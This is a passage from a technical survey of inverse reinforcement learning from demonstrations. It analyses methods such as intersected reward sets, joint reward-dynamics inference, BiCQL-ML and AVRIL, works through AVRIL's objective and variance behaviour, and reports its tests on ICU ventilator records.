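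The problem with the muffin-eater also arises when the environment is unknown. With β = 1, the Boltzmann likelihood gives a muffin choice a probability of 0.47 under both the first and the third candidate, so a log containing only muffins can't change their relative probabilities. An expert who followed the Boltzmann model would sometimes eat the cake, which would be strong evidence against the third candidate. Occasional mistakes therefore provide evidence about the reward, and they also add transitions to the log that a perfect expert would never produce.

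### Several imperfect demonstrators

Mistakes can be useful even when no expert is available. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a group of demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far its return falls short of the best. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. This amounts to a separate non-compatibility threshold for each demonstrator.

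Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time on untried actions and has a low enough limit. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 100 state-action pairs and the new one spends a fifth of its discounted time on others, a limit below 0.2/100 = 0.002 is enough when the rewards are scaled to sum to 1. They also prove that a group can identify rewards that favour the true optimal policy even if no member comes close to that policy. This requires the demonstrators to expose every bad reward between them and the relevant limits to be nearly exact.

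The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and planned as if the others did not exist. The table gives the shortfall of the true optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, where 0 is perfect. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt), uses a probabilistic model of the demonstrators to fit a single reward to all the demonstrations.

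| Demonstrators | Intersected sets | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

MaxEnt barely improved because it assigns high reward to what demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them ignored any given portal. A Bayesian method with the Boltzmann likelihood could make the same error, since it would treat each ignored portal as a deliberate, if noisy, choice. In a second test, a small language model learned from up to five demonstrators, who could each use a different one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned reward was higher for the correct response than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The average over groups of one to five demonstrators was 70%, compared with 32% for MaxEnt.

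The method's weak point is its declared limits, because a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows them. The method also doesn't remove the need for the dynamics. The grid version solves a linear program that contains the transition probabilities, and the version for large problems checks the Bellman condition only on logged states and actions.

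### Inferring the dynamics along with the reward

The demonstrators on the grid were not careless. They planned perfectly in a world that lacked most of the portals. This suggests making the dynamics a second unknown:

$$p(R,P \mid D) \;\propto\; p(R)\,p(P)\prod_{(s,a,s')\in D} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_{R,P}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_{R,P}(s,a')\big)}\; P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Because P is now unknown, the transition factor no longer cancels. The recorded outcomes inform the estimated dynamics through this factor, and the expert's choices also inform them through the Boltzmann factor, as in the hiker example. ValueWalk can sample both rewards and dynamics in small problems, but the number of unknowns grows quickly. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards and 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 free transition probabilities.

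Earlier researchers looked for methods that need less computation. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Dimitrakakis, 2014) avoids estimating a model, and one of its two algorithms also removes the planning step by representing the policy and the values with the same parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) fits both unknowns by gradient steps and reports more accurate estimates of both on a synthetic problem and a transfer task. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) infers a posterior over the dynamics, rather than the reward, from near-optimal trajectories.

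Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the true dynamics from the expert's beliefs about them. Their unknowns are the reward and the expert's internal model, P̂. The expert plans in P̂, and its policy π̂ includes a bonus for randomness, as in IQ-Learn. Their objective is the sum over the recorded transitions of

$$\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$$

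The second term is the logarithm of the prior. The constant λ sets how accurate the learner assumes the expert's beliefs are. The larger λ is, the better those beliefs must predict the recorded transitions, and with λ near zero the expert may believe almost anything. The prior is unusual because it depends on the demonstrations. With λ = 1, the objective has the same form as the joint posterior above with flat priors.

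Some such restriction is necessary. Wei and colleagues show that without one, any change in the dynamics can be offset by a change in the reward:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P'(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V(s')$$

The Q-values and the policy stay exactly the same. This is the ambiguity in the opening example, where raising the chance of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the implied reward from 1.5 to −2.1. The prior reduces the ambiguity for recorded actions but doesn't directly restrict beliefs about untried ones.

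### Why a joint fit produces cautious policies

Where the prior leaves the model free, the objective pushes it towards pessimism. The log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Wei and colleagues add these terms up along the expert's trajectories, with discounting. If P̂ predicts the recorded transitions well, each next-state value nearly cancels against the −V(s) of the following step. What remains is roughly

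$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The dynamics model P̂ affects the objective only through V(s₀), the value of the starting state when planning in P̂, and the objective rises as that value falls. The model can't lower the value by distorting recorded transitions, so it predicts that untried actions lead to low-value states. An apprentice that plans in this model therefore stays close to what the data cover.

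This pessimism is useful for finding a safe policy, but it is less reliable as a statement about the environment because it comes from a lack of data. Wei and colleagues also compute only a MAP estimate of the reward and the dynamics, although they say that standard approximations could provide the full posterior. In the hiker example, three combinations of map and lake value tie for the highest posterior probability, at 0.33 each, and a MAP search would return one of them without showing that the other two are equally probable.

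On a 5 × 5 grid, Wei and colleagues trained on 100 expert trajectories and converted the learned rewards into weights that add up to one. All the weight should be on the goal corner. The corner received 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. A two-stage method, which fits the dynamics first and then keeps them fixed, gave it 0.36. With the smallest λ, the learned model also contained many impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. These moves made the goal easier to reach than it really is, and so accounted for part of the expert's success in the learned model.

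Wei and colleagues ran their main test on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each of the nine settings combined ten expert trajectories for one robot with one of three logs of transitions. At least one of their two algorithms beat all the comparison methods in six settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, ML-IRL, a two-stage method that penalises visits to states where its model is uncertain, did clearly better. Wei and colleagues suggest that this log covered too little of the expert's behaviour, which made their worst-case model too cautious. They took the comparison scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. For large λ, the version of their algorithm that optimises the full objective usually scored higher than the simplified one, but its training was less stable.

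These scores measure the policy's return and provide no evidence about the accuracy of the inferred beliefs. The method also keeps a form of the inner loop, alternating between training the policy inside the model and making small updates to the reward and the dynamics. The model's accuracy matters a lot. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between apprentice and expert in which the dynamics error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)² and the policy error by only 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

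### Conservative values without a model

Another approach applies the caution to the Q-values and skips the dynamics model. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between two updates. One trains a Q-function for the current reward with conservative Q-learning, which adds this penalty to the usual Bellman error:

$$\kappa\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in D}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The penalty lowers the values of actions missing from the log and raises the values of recorded ones, and κ sets its strength. The other update fits a reward network to the implied reward, which is Q(s,a) minus γ times the soft maximum of the next state's Q-values. This update uses only the one recorded next state, but it avoids the variance problem of a squared prior penalty because regression estimates an average.

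The conservative penalty also equals κ times the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, so minimising it pushes the Q-function to imitate whoever produced the log. If the log includes other people's transitions as well as the expert's, the Q-function partly imitates them too. Park's convergence proof doesn't show how well this works, because it assumes a reward update that maximises the expert's likelihood. The actual algorithm uses regression instead because, as Park notes, that likelihood doesn't change with the reward when the Q-function is fixed.

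Park tested BiCQL-ML on four MuJoCo tasks and presents the results as learning curves. With one expert trajectory, it did best on three tasks. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it came slightly behind ValueDICE, an imitation method that matches how often the expert visits each state and action. With ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or beat ValueDICE on all four tasks, and both came close to the best possible return on HalfCheetah and Hopper. To get these scores, Park trained a policy on the learned reward in the simulator, so only the reward learning was offline. Behavioural cloning, one of the comparison methods, uses no simulator. BiCQL-ML returns a single reward with no measure of uncertainty.

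Conservative methods can also interact with the environment throughout training. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use offline reinforcement learning algorithms in the inner loop to reduce exploration. In their example, the expert always turns left in a binary tree. An ordinary learner may have to search every leaf for a reward, and a tree with 20 levels of choices has about a million leaves. A learner that assumes low values for untried actions goes left without searching. The method isn't offline, though, because after each round it runs the new policy in the real environment to collect more data and correct mistakes.

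### What each method needs besides demonstrations

| Method | Additional data or knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk with unknown dynamics | A prior over transition probabilities | Samples of rewards and dynamics, in small problems |
| PIRLO | A transition log that covers the expert's actions | Inner and outer sets of rewards |
| CATY-IRL | Live exploration | Acceptance or rejection of each reward |
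| Intersected sets | A limit for each demonstrator; dynamics or logged transitions | A set of rewards, and one chosen from it |
| Joint fit by Wei and colleagues | A transition log and a value for λ | One reward, one dynamics model and a policy |
| BiCQL-ML | Logged transitions; a simulator for the tested policies | One reward and its Q-function |
| Pessimistic inner loop | Repeated runs in the environment | One reward and a policy |

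A hospital that has only records of its own doctors' decisions lacks most of these options. Records from hospitals with different treatment habits could serve as auxiliary transitions, showing what happens after treatments that the first hospital's doctors never chose. Without such records, a method like AVRIL has to rely on its prior and on the similarity between patients for anything the doctors never tried.

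## AVRIL: learning a reward distribution and a policy together from logged data

Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) for the demonstrations-only setting, with hospital records as the main application. It trains two neural networks together. One gives a probability distribution over the reward in any state, and the other gives Q-values, which provide the apprentice policy without any planning. Because AVRIL has no inner loop, Chan and van der Schaar estimate that it trains faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need.

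The program splits the demonstrations into overlapping records (s, a, s′, a′), each containing a state, the action taken there, and the next state and action. A trajectory of ten steps gives nine records, because the last step has no successor.

### Why the evidence lower bound is hard to use here

AVRIL starts from the ELBO. With the Boltzmann likelihood written out, it is

$$\mathcal{F}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim q_\phi}\Big[\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \frac{\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta Q_R(s,b))}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)$$

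Here q_φ is the approximate posterior, and Q_R contains the Q-values under the reward R. The distribution q_φ is a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² come from the reward network, which has weights φ. The prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero and unit variance. Chan and van der Schaar chose both for simplicity and say that other distributions would also work.

The second term has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian, but the first is difficult to compute. Training adjusts φ by gradient steps, which requires calculating how a small change in φ affects the fit to the data. Changing φ changes the rewards drawn from q_φ, which changes the Q-values and therefore the probabilities of the expert's actions. The first and last of these relationships have simple formulas. The middle one requires the Q-values as a smooth function of the reward, but a planner only returns the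 Q-values for one particular reward.

Chan and van der Schaar reject the approach of drawing a reward from q_φ, training a network to predict that reward's Q-values, and then differentiating through the whole training run. This would bring back the inner loop, and the gradient calculation would have to work backwards through every update of the training run, with no fixed limit on how many there are.

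### One Q-network and a constraint

AVRIL uses a single Q-network, with weights θ, for the whole distribution of rewards. The AVRIL paper calls this "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and can't represent many at once. The method aims instead for a policy that reflects the expected reward.

Simply putting the Q-network into the ELBO would not work, because the demonstrations would have no effect on the inferred reward. The first term would depend only on θ and the second only on φ, so training would fit the Q-network to the expert's actions and make the reward distribution equal to the prior.

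AVRIL therefore needs a link between the two networks. It computes an implied reward from the Q-network by the subtraction that ValueWalk also uses, but with the recorded next action in place of the best one. It then requires this implied reward to be reasonably likely under the reward network's Gaussian:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)\big] < \varepsilon$$

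This constraint requires the networks to agree and also limits the Gaussian's variance. Suppose the Gaussian's mean exactly equals the implied reward and its variance is 1, the same as the prior's. The left-hand side is then 0.92, so any ε below 0.92 forces the distribution to be narrower than the prior. With ε = 0, the variance must be below 0.16.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraint into a third term with weight λ. The objective that AVRIL maximises is

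$$\mathcal{F}(\phi,\theta) = \sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D} \Big[\log \frac{\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,b))} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

The first term measures the fit to the expert's actions, the second keeps the reward distribution near the prior, and the third, the consistency term, links the two networks. In exact constrained optimisation, ε would determine λ, but AVRIL drops ε and the user sets λ by hand. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

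### One training step

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network (φ) | A state, plus an action if rewards depend on actions | The mean and variance of a Gaussian over the reward |
| Q-network (θ) | A state | A Q-value for each action |

Both networks start with arbitrary weights. The program then repeats four steps until the objective stops improving:

1. Draw a random batch of b records from the n in the log.
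2. Run the reward network on each (s, a), and the Q-network on each s and s′.
3. Compute the three terms, add them up over the batch, and multiply by n/b to estimate the total over the whole log.
4. Move θ and φ a small step in the direction that raises this estimate.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) also published code for the method. The code's example run on CartPole uses 5,000 such steps with batches of 64 records.

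In an example with a single record and two possible actions, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The Q-network assigns a value of 2 to the recorded action, 1 to the other action and 1.5 to the recorded next action. The implied reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65. The reward network gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8.

The recorded action has probability 0.73, so the first term is −0.31. The KL divergence from the standard normal prior is 0.03. The log-density of 0.65 under the reward network's Gaussian is −0.93, which becomes −0.47 when multiplied by λ. The objective for this record is therefore −0.81.

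The gradient shows how the step would change each output if the program could adjust the outputs separately. The reward mean rises towards 0.65, and the variance falls. The value of the next action rises, which lowers the implied reward towards the mean. The value of the recorded action hardly changes, because the first term pushes it up with a gradient of 0.27 and the consistency term pushes it down with one of 0.28. The value of the untried action falls because it appears only in the first term, which pushes it down.

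Chan and van der Schaar compare AVRIL to a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an input into a few hidden variables and a decoder network reconstructs the input from them. In AVRIL, the reward is the hidden variable and the Q-network acts as the decoder. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the Q-network never takes a particular reward as input.

### Behavioural cloning with a preference for small rewards

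Without the second and third terms, AVRIL is ordinary behavioural cloning. The first term is the standard training objective for a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state, with βQ as the classifier's raw scores. Adding the same constant to every action's score in a state doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

The other two terms remove this freedom. Adding f(s) to every Q-value in state s changes the implied reward by potential shaping with Φ = −f, so the choice among the shaped rewards depends on the prior, just as the choice in IQ-Learn depends on the penalty.

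Chan and van der Schaar prove a proposition about which rewards the prior favours. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the KL divergence from a standard normal prior is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\big)$$

If the constraint holds in the sense that μ equals the implied reward, the first part becomes

$$\tfrac12\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)^2$$

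and the rest depends only on the variance. Maximising the objective is then behavioural cloning with a squared penalty on implied rewards, which pulls them towards zero. This is very close to the offline objective of IQ-Learn. The penalty also ties each action's value to the value of what follows, information that plain behavioural cloning ignores.

A squared penalty generally makes rewards small without making most of them exactly zero, although the paper calls it a sparsity regulariser. The total penalty is even lower for two rewards of 1, where it is 1, than for rewards of 2 and 0, where it is 2.

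The proof also treats the expected implied reward as if it were the recorded one. When transitions are random, a squared penalty on recorded rewards is too large on average, as Kang's formula showed. AVRIL itself uses a single mean for all records of the same state and action, so the KL term applies to that mean, and the scatter in recorded rewards affects the consistency term instead.

### Rewards for states or for actions

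The published code lets the user make the reward depend on the state alone or on the state and action together. Chan and van der Schaar argue that a state-only reward forces the Q-network to account for the dynamics, whereas with a state-action reward some information about the dynamics leaks into the reward and the policy gets worse.

Suppose doctors gave two different treatments to patients in the same state, and the first led to a next value of 10 and the second to 8. With a state-only reward, both records share one Gaussian, so the consistency term favours Q-values that imply the same reward for both. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values should then differ by 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8, and at β = 1 the doctors should choose the first treatment 86% of the time. With a state-action reward, each treatment has its own Gaussian, so the two Q-values could be equal if the second treatment's immediate reward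 were 1.8 higher. The recorded outcomes therefore restrict the policy less.

A state-only reward is too restrictive if the expert cares about the action itself. For example, a doctor may avoid ventilation partly because it is unpleasant for the patient, and a state-only reward can represent that unpleasantness only through ventilation's effects on later states. Chan and van der Schaar also note that a state-action reward may be easier to interpret. The choice matters less when each state appears in the log with only one action, because no two logged actions have to share a state's reward.

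### What one Q-function leaves out

AVRIL's largest approximation is using one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards. In a known environment, the Q-values determine the reward exactly, so all the spread in a true posterior over rewards comes from uncertainty about the Q-values. AVRIL doesn't represent this uncertainty, so each record gives a single implied reward, and the Gaussian around it has a width only because the KL term penalizes narrow distributions. Bajgar and colleagues say this is why AVRIL's posterior variance is too small.

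The approximation also changes how the demonstrations affect the width of the reward distribution. The fit term in the ELBO is an average over rewards, which penalises uncertainty where the data are informative. If one action's Q-value exceeds the other's by exactly 1 and β is 1, the log-probability of the better action is −0.31. If the gap is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, the average log-probability falls to about −0.41. Each further observation adds to this loss, so the penalty on a wide distribution grows with the data. In AVRIL, the first term uses only the Q-network, so it does not directly penalise width.

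*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to several kinds of feedback and partly restores this pressure. It learns from demonstrations, trajectory comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. To draw a reward, it multiplies the reward network's standard deviation by a random number and adds the mean, which lets gradients pass back to the network. The likelihoods of comparisons and ratings depend directly on a trajectory's total reward, so these data can narrow the distribution as they would in a normal ELBO. Demonstrations still affect the reward through a single Q-network.

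AVRIL also replaces an expectation over next states and actions with the recorded ones. When ValueWalk has only a log, it too uses the recorded next state, but it takes the best next action. Suppose an action worth 2 leads to a state with actions worth 1.5 and 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. AVRIL's implied reward is 0.65 if the expert's recorded next action is the better one and 1.55 if it is the worse one. At β = 1, the average over the expert's choices is 0.89. Using the best next action, as ValueWalk does, always gives 0.65. The two differ because AVRIL's derivation uses the value of continuing with the expert's own policy, including its mistakes, while the optimal Q-value assumes that every later action is the best one. The gap is small for a reliable expert.

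As a further simplification, the objective applies the KL term to each record separately. The prior is nominally a Gaussian process, but applying the term this way ignores the prior's correlations between similar states, which get similar rewards only because one network produces them all. The posterior also treats rewards as independent, which loses information because behaviour often constrains combinations of rewards. In the nine-square gridworld that Bajgar and colleagues used in 2024, the samples showed that the goal's reward could be negative only if other squares' rewards were negative too, since the expert might have been heading to the goal to escape them.

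### How λ sets the width

The paper doesn't analyse how λ affects the variance, but a short calculation does so for a simple case. Take one demonstrated point with a standard normal prior, and hold the implied reward fixed at 0. The best mean is then also 0. Writing v for the variance, the parts of the objective that depend on it are

$$-\tfrac12\big(v - \log v\big) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log v \;=\; \tfrac{1-\lambda}{2}\log v - \tfrac{v}{2}$$

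For λ below 1, this expression is largest at v = 1 − λ. At λ = 1, only −v/2 remains, so the best variance is zero. For λ above 1, the expression grows without limit as v approaches zero.

| λ | Best variance | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.56 to 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.16 to 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.52 to 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| 1 or more | 0 | A single point |

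In this case the width of the posterior depends only on the user's choice of λ, not on what the expert did or how reliably. For λ above 1, AVRIL's objective is also no longer a lower bound on log p(D), because it can become arbitrarily large, while the log-probability of a list of discrete actions can't be greater than zero.

More data do not reduce this variance. If the same state and action appear 100 times with the same implied reward, the objective contains 100 copies of both the KL term and the consistency term, so they still balance at a variance of 1 − λ. A Bayesian calculation would count the prior once and the likelihood 100 times. In the example with a gap of 1 between two actions, suppose the prior variance is 1 and the mean stays at 1. After n observations, the gap variance that maximises the ELBO is then roughly 1/(1 + 0.2n), which is about 0.05 for 100 observations.

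The best variance depends on how many consistency terms the program counts for each KL term. With k of them, it is 1 − kλ. Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 model-based version of AVRIL counts the prior once per state but the consistency term once for each action in each state. With five actions, the variance in the simple case would reach zero at λ = 0.2 instead of 1. Baur and colleagues set separate weights for the prior and consistency terms by hand. If their consistency term has the same form as AVRIL's, only the ratio of the two weights affects the variance in this calculation.

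The simple case leaves out several things that matter in a real run, including that implied rewards are rarely zero. If the implied reward is 1 and λ is 0.5, the best mean is 0.40 and the best variance is 0.74, up from 0.5 in the simple case. The variance is larger because the prior keeps the mean away from the implied reward, so the Gaussian has to widen to cover the difference. For λ above 1, the objective still has no upper limit, because the mean can move onto the implied reward while the variance shrinks toward zero.

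Records of the same point can also imply different rewards, and this scatter prevents a complete collapse. Suppose half the records imply a reward of −3 and half imply 6, as in the earlier example of random transitions. At λ = 1, the best Gaussian has a mean of 0.26 and a variance of 4.7. As λ increases, the variance approaches 20.25, the variance of the implied rewards. This variance measures the randomness of the environment, not uncertainty about the reward, and it would be just as large if the learner knew the true reward of 1.5 exactly.

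In a neural network, the same weights produce the means and variances for many states, so moving one state's variance to its best value also affects similar states. Differences among similar states therefore act much like scatter at a single state.

Finally, the Q-network changes throughout training, so the implied rewards do too. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) points out that reinforcement learning normally keeps the reward fixed while it trains the Q-network, whereas AVRIL optimises both together. Training can therefore reduce a disagreement by moving the Q-network's implied reward towards the reward network's mean, rather than moving the mean towards the implied reward. For these reasons, 1 − λ is not a reliable prediction for a real run. The calculation does show why moderate changes in λ can move the posterior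 from nearly the prior to nearly a point, as Bajgar and colleagues observed.

### Actions and states missing from the log

All three terms use only recorded states and actions, except that the first also includes the Q-values of untried actions in recorded states. As a result, the Q-network can fit the expert's actions almost perfectly while implying a reward of 0 for all of them, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose that each recorded state appears with only one action, as usually happens when states are continuous and never repeat exactly. If the Q-network gives every recorded action a value of 0 and every untried action a value of −5, then with four actions and β = 1, each of the expert's actions has probability 0.98. Every implied reward is 0 − γ × 0 = 0, the most probable value under the prior.

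The fit keeps improving as the values of untried actions are lowered, and the objective does not penalize this. For λ below 1, the objective therefore approaches its maximum with a mean reward of zero and a variance of 1 − λ at every recorded point. The inferred reward distribution would be the same whatever the expert had done, even though the policy would copy the expert perfectly.

This happens because the prior never applies to untried actions. If an untried action has a Q-value of −5 and leads to a state worth 0, its implied reward is −5, which is five standard deviations from the prior mean. A full Bayesian calculation would include that reward and therefore give the explanation a very low prior probability.

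Real networks may not reach this optimum, because the Q-network can't set the values for each state independently and training may stop early. The optimum is also harder to reach when the expert takes different actions in the same state, because the likelihood then requires a particular gap between two recorded Q-values. The learned reward can therefore contain information about the expert's goals, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

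Knowing the dynamics closes this gap. Bajgar and colleagues built versions of AVRIL that use the dynamics to evaluate the consistency term for every state and action, including those the expert never tried. A very low Q-value then implies a very low reward, which the prior penalises. A log of auxiliary transitions could do the same for the actions it covers.

The objective also has no term for the reward at the last step of each trajectory, because the last state and action appear only as the second half of the previous record. In Lunar Lander, that step can include a bonus of 100 for landing or a penalty of 100 for crashing.

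The objective has no terms for states that the expert never visited. If the program stores a separate mean and variance for each state, those for unvisited states keep their starting values. An initial variance of 1 would then reflect only the initialisation, even though it would look like appropriate uncertainty. If a network produces the means and variances, it extrapolates to unvisited states from the recorded ones, and may give them narrow distributions just because training narrowed the distributions elsewhere.

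Adding KL terms for unvisited states would at least make the output return to the prior there. These terms require no transitions, so they could be computed for any plausible patient state. The output would then reflect ignorance about unvisited states, but it would still miss what the expert's avoidance of a state reveals. On the nine-square grid, the expert walked around the unsafe square, so it never appeared in the demonstrations, and the original AVRIL therefore gave it a reward no lower than most others. Bajgar and colleagues note that ValueWalk would have the same problem without a model of the environment.

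## AVRIL's first tests on hospital records, control tasks and a gridworld

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive-care records, three simulated control tasks and a small gridworld. The hospital and control scores measure the policy. The evidence about the inferred reward comes from a retraining experiment, two plots and the gridworld. They compared the inferred reward with a known true reward only in the gridworld.

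### Ventilators and antibiotics

The hospital data came from MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which covers nearly 40,000 adults treated in one hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. Each trajectory gives one patient's condition and treatment each day. The simpler of the two tasks is to choose whether to put the patient on a ventilator. The other adds the choice of whether to give antibiotics, which makes four options.

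The records contain no reward, so Chan and van der Schaar scored each policy on how well it predicted clinicians' actions in trajectories held out of training. Accuracy is the share of actions predicted correctly. In the ventilator task, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the policy ranks a randomly chosen ventilated case above a randomly chosen unventilated one. Average precision measures how many of the policy's highest-ranked cases received the treatment.

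The comparison methods included behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and three others. Reward-regularised classification (RCAL) is behavioural cloning with a penalty on implied rewards. The deep successor feature network (DSFN) produces both a reward and a policy, as AVRIL does. Energy-based distribution matching (EDM) learns a policy together with a model of which states the expert visits. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) introduced it in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*. All the methods used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The row "Retrained" shows results for a policy trained afterwards on AVRIL's reward.

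| Ventilator only | Accuracy | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 ± 0.007 | 0.916 ± 0.002 | 0.904 ± 0.003 |
| ValueDICE | 0.879 ± 0.002 | 0.915 ± 0.002 | 0.904 ± 0.003 |
| RCAL | 0.870 ± 0.012 | 0.916 ± 0.003 | 0.904 ± 0.005 |
| DSFN | 0.869 ± 0.005 | 0.905 ± 0.003 | 0.885 ± 0.001 |
| EDM | 0.882 ± 0.011 | 0.920 ± 0.002 | 0.909 ± 0.003 |
| Retrained | 0.875 ± 0.010 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.927 ± 0.002 |
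| AVRIL | 0.891 ± 0.002 | 0.917 ± 0.001 | 0.940 ± 0.001 |

| Ventilator and antibiotics | Accuracy | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.700 ± 0.009 | 0.864 ± 0.003 | 0.665 ± 0.009 |
| ValueDICE | 0.710 ± 0.005 | 0.863 ± 0.002 | 0.675 ± 0.004 |
| RCAL | 0.702 ± 0.008 | 0.865 ± 0.004 | 0.669 ± 0.006 |
| DSFN | 0.683 ± 0.007 | 0.856 ± 0.002 | 0.670 ± 0.004 |
| EDM | 0.716 ± 0.008 | 0.873 ± 0.002 | 0.682 ± 0.004 |
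| Retrained | 0.718 ± 0.010 | 0.864 ± 0.002 | 0.665 ± 0.005 |
| AVRIL | 0.754 ± 0.001 | 0.884 ± 0.000 | 0.708 ± 0.002 |

With four options, AVRIL clearly leads. Its accuracy is 0.038 higher than EDM's, nearly five times the two stated errors combined, and its leads on the other two measures are more than five times the combined error. The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but if they are standard errors, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

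With ventilation alone, AVRIL's accuracy is 0.009 higher than EDM's, but this lead is smaller than EDM's error of 0.011, and EDM has the higher AUC. Jarrett and colleagues had also reported an accuracy of 0.891 for EDM on this task over 50 repeats, the same as AVRIL's. With four options they reported 0.720 for EDM, so AVRIL keeps its advantage there whichever EDM figure is used.

The large gap in average precision on the ventilator task is harder to interpret. AVRIL and the policy retrained on its reward are the only two methods whose average precision exceeds their AUC. The retrained policy has the lowest AUC in the table but the second-highest average precision. This can happen because the two measures emphasise different parts of the ranking. But average precision also depends on which action counts as positive, so a difference in the calculation could produce the same pattern.

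AVRIL without its two reward terms is behavioural cloning, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of what those terms add. AVRIL's accuracy was higher by 0.018 in the first task and 0.054 in the second. RCAL also penalises implied rewards but scored about the same as behavioural cloning, so a penalty on rewards can't fully explain AVRIL's gain. The experiments don't show which difference between AVRIL and RCAL matters.

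Random choice has an accuracy of about 0.50 with two options and 0.25 with four, according to Jarrett and colleagues. Repeating the previous day's treatment would be a more demanding baseline, since patients often stay on a ventilator for several days, but Chan and van der Schaar did not include it.

### What agreement with doctors measures

Agreement with clinicians shows how well a policy imitates them, but not whether the treatment was good, because copying a common mistake raises the score. The test patients' states also result from the clinicians' decisions, so the score does not show how the policy would handle states that its own decisions led to.

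Agreement also does not identify the reward, as an earlier study of the same database illustrates. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied Bayesian IRL to decisions about taking patients off ventilators and choosing doses of the sedative propofol. The study used 707 hospital admissions, with 141 held out for testing, and estimated the patients' condition every ten minutes. Its eight actions combined two ventilator settings with four levels of sedation.

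Their reward was a weighted sum of seven parts, including one that rewarded keeping vital signs in a healthy range and one that penalized time on the ventilator. An MCMC sampler proposed the weights, and for each proposal a planner based on decision trees learned Q-values from logged transitions. The method therefore kept the inner loop but needed no simulator.

| Reward weights | Agreement with clinicians' joint action |
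|---|---|
| Learned by Bayesian IRL | 53.9% |
| All seven equal | 53.5% |
| Three random sets | 14.1% to 23.5% |

The learned weights were far from equal, which would have been 0.14 each. Time on the ventilator had a weight of 0.28 and vital signs had 0.26, while the penalty for putting a patient back on the ventilator had only 0.02. The test could rule out the random weights, but it could hardly distinguish the learned weights from equal ones, even though the two imply quite different priorities. Yu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the learned weights as the doctors' priorities. They report only the final weights, although a Bayesian method could have shown how wide a range of weights fits the data.

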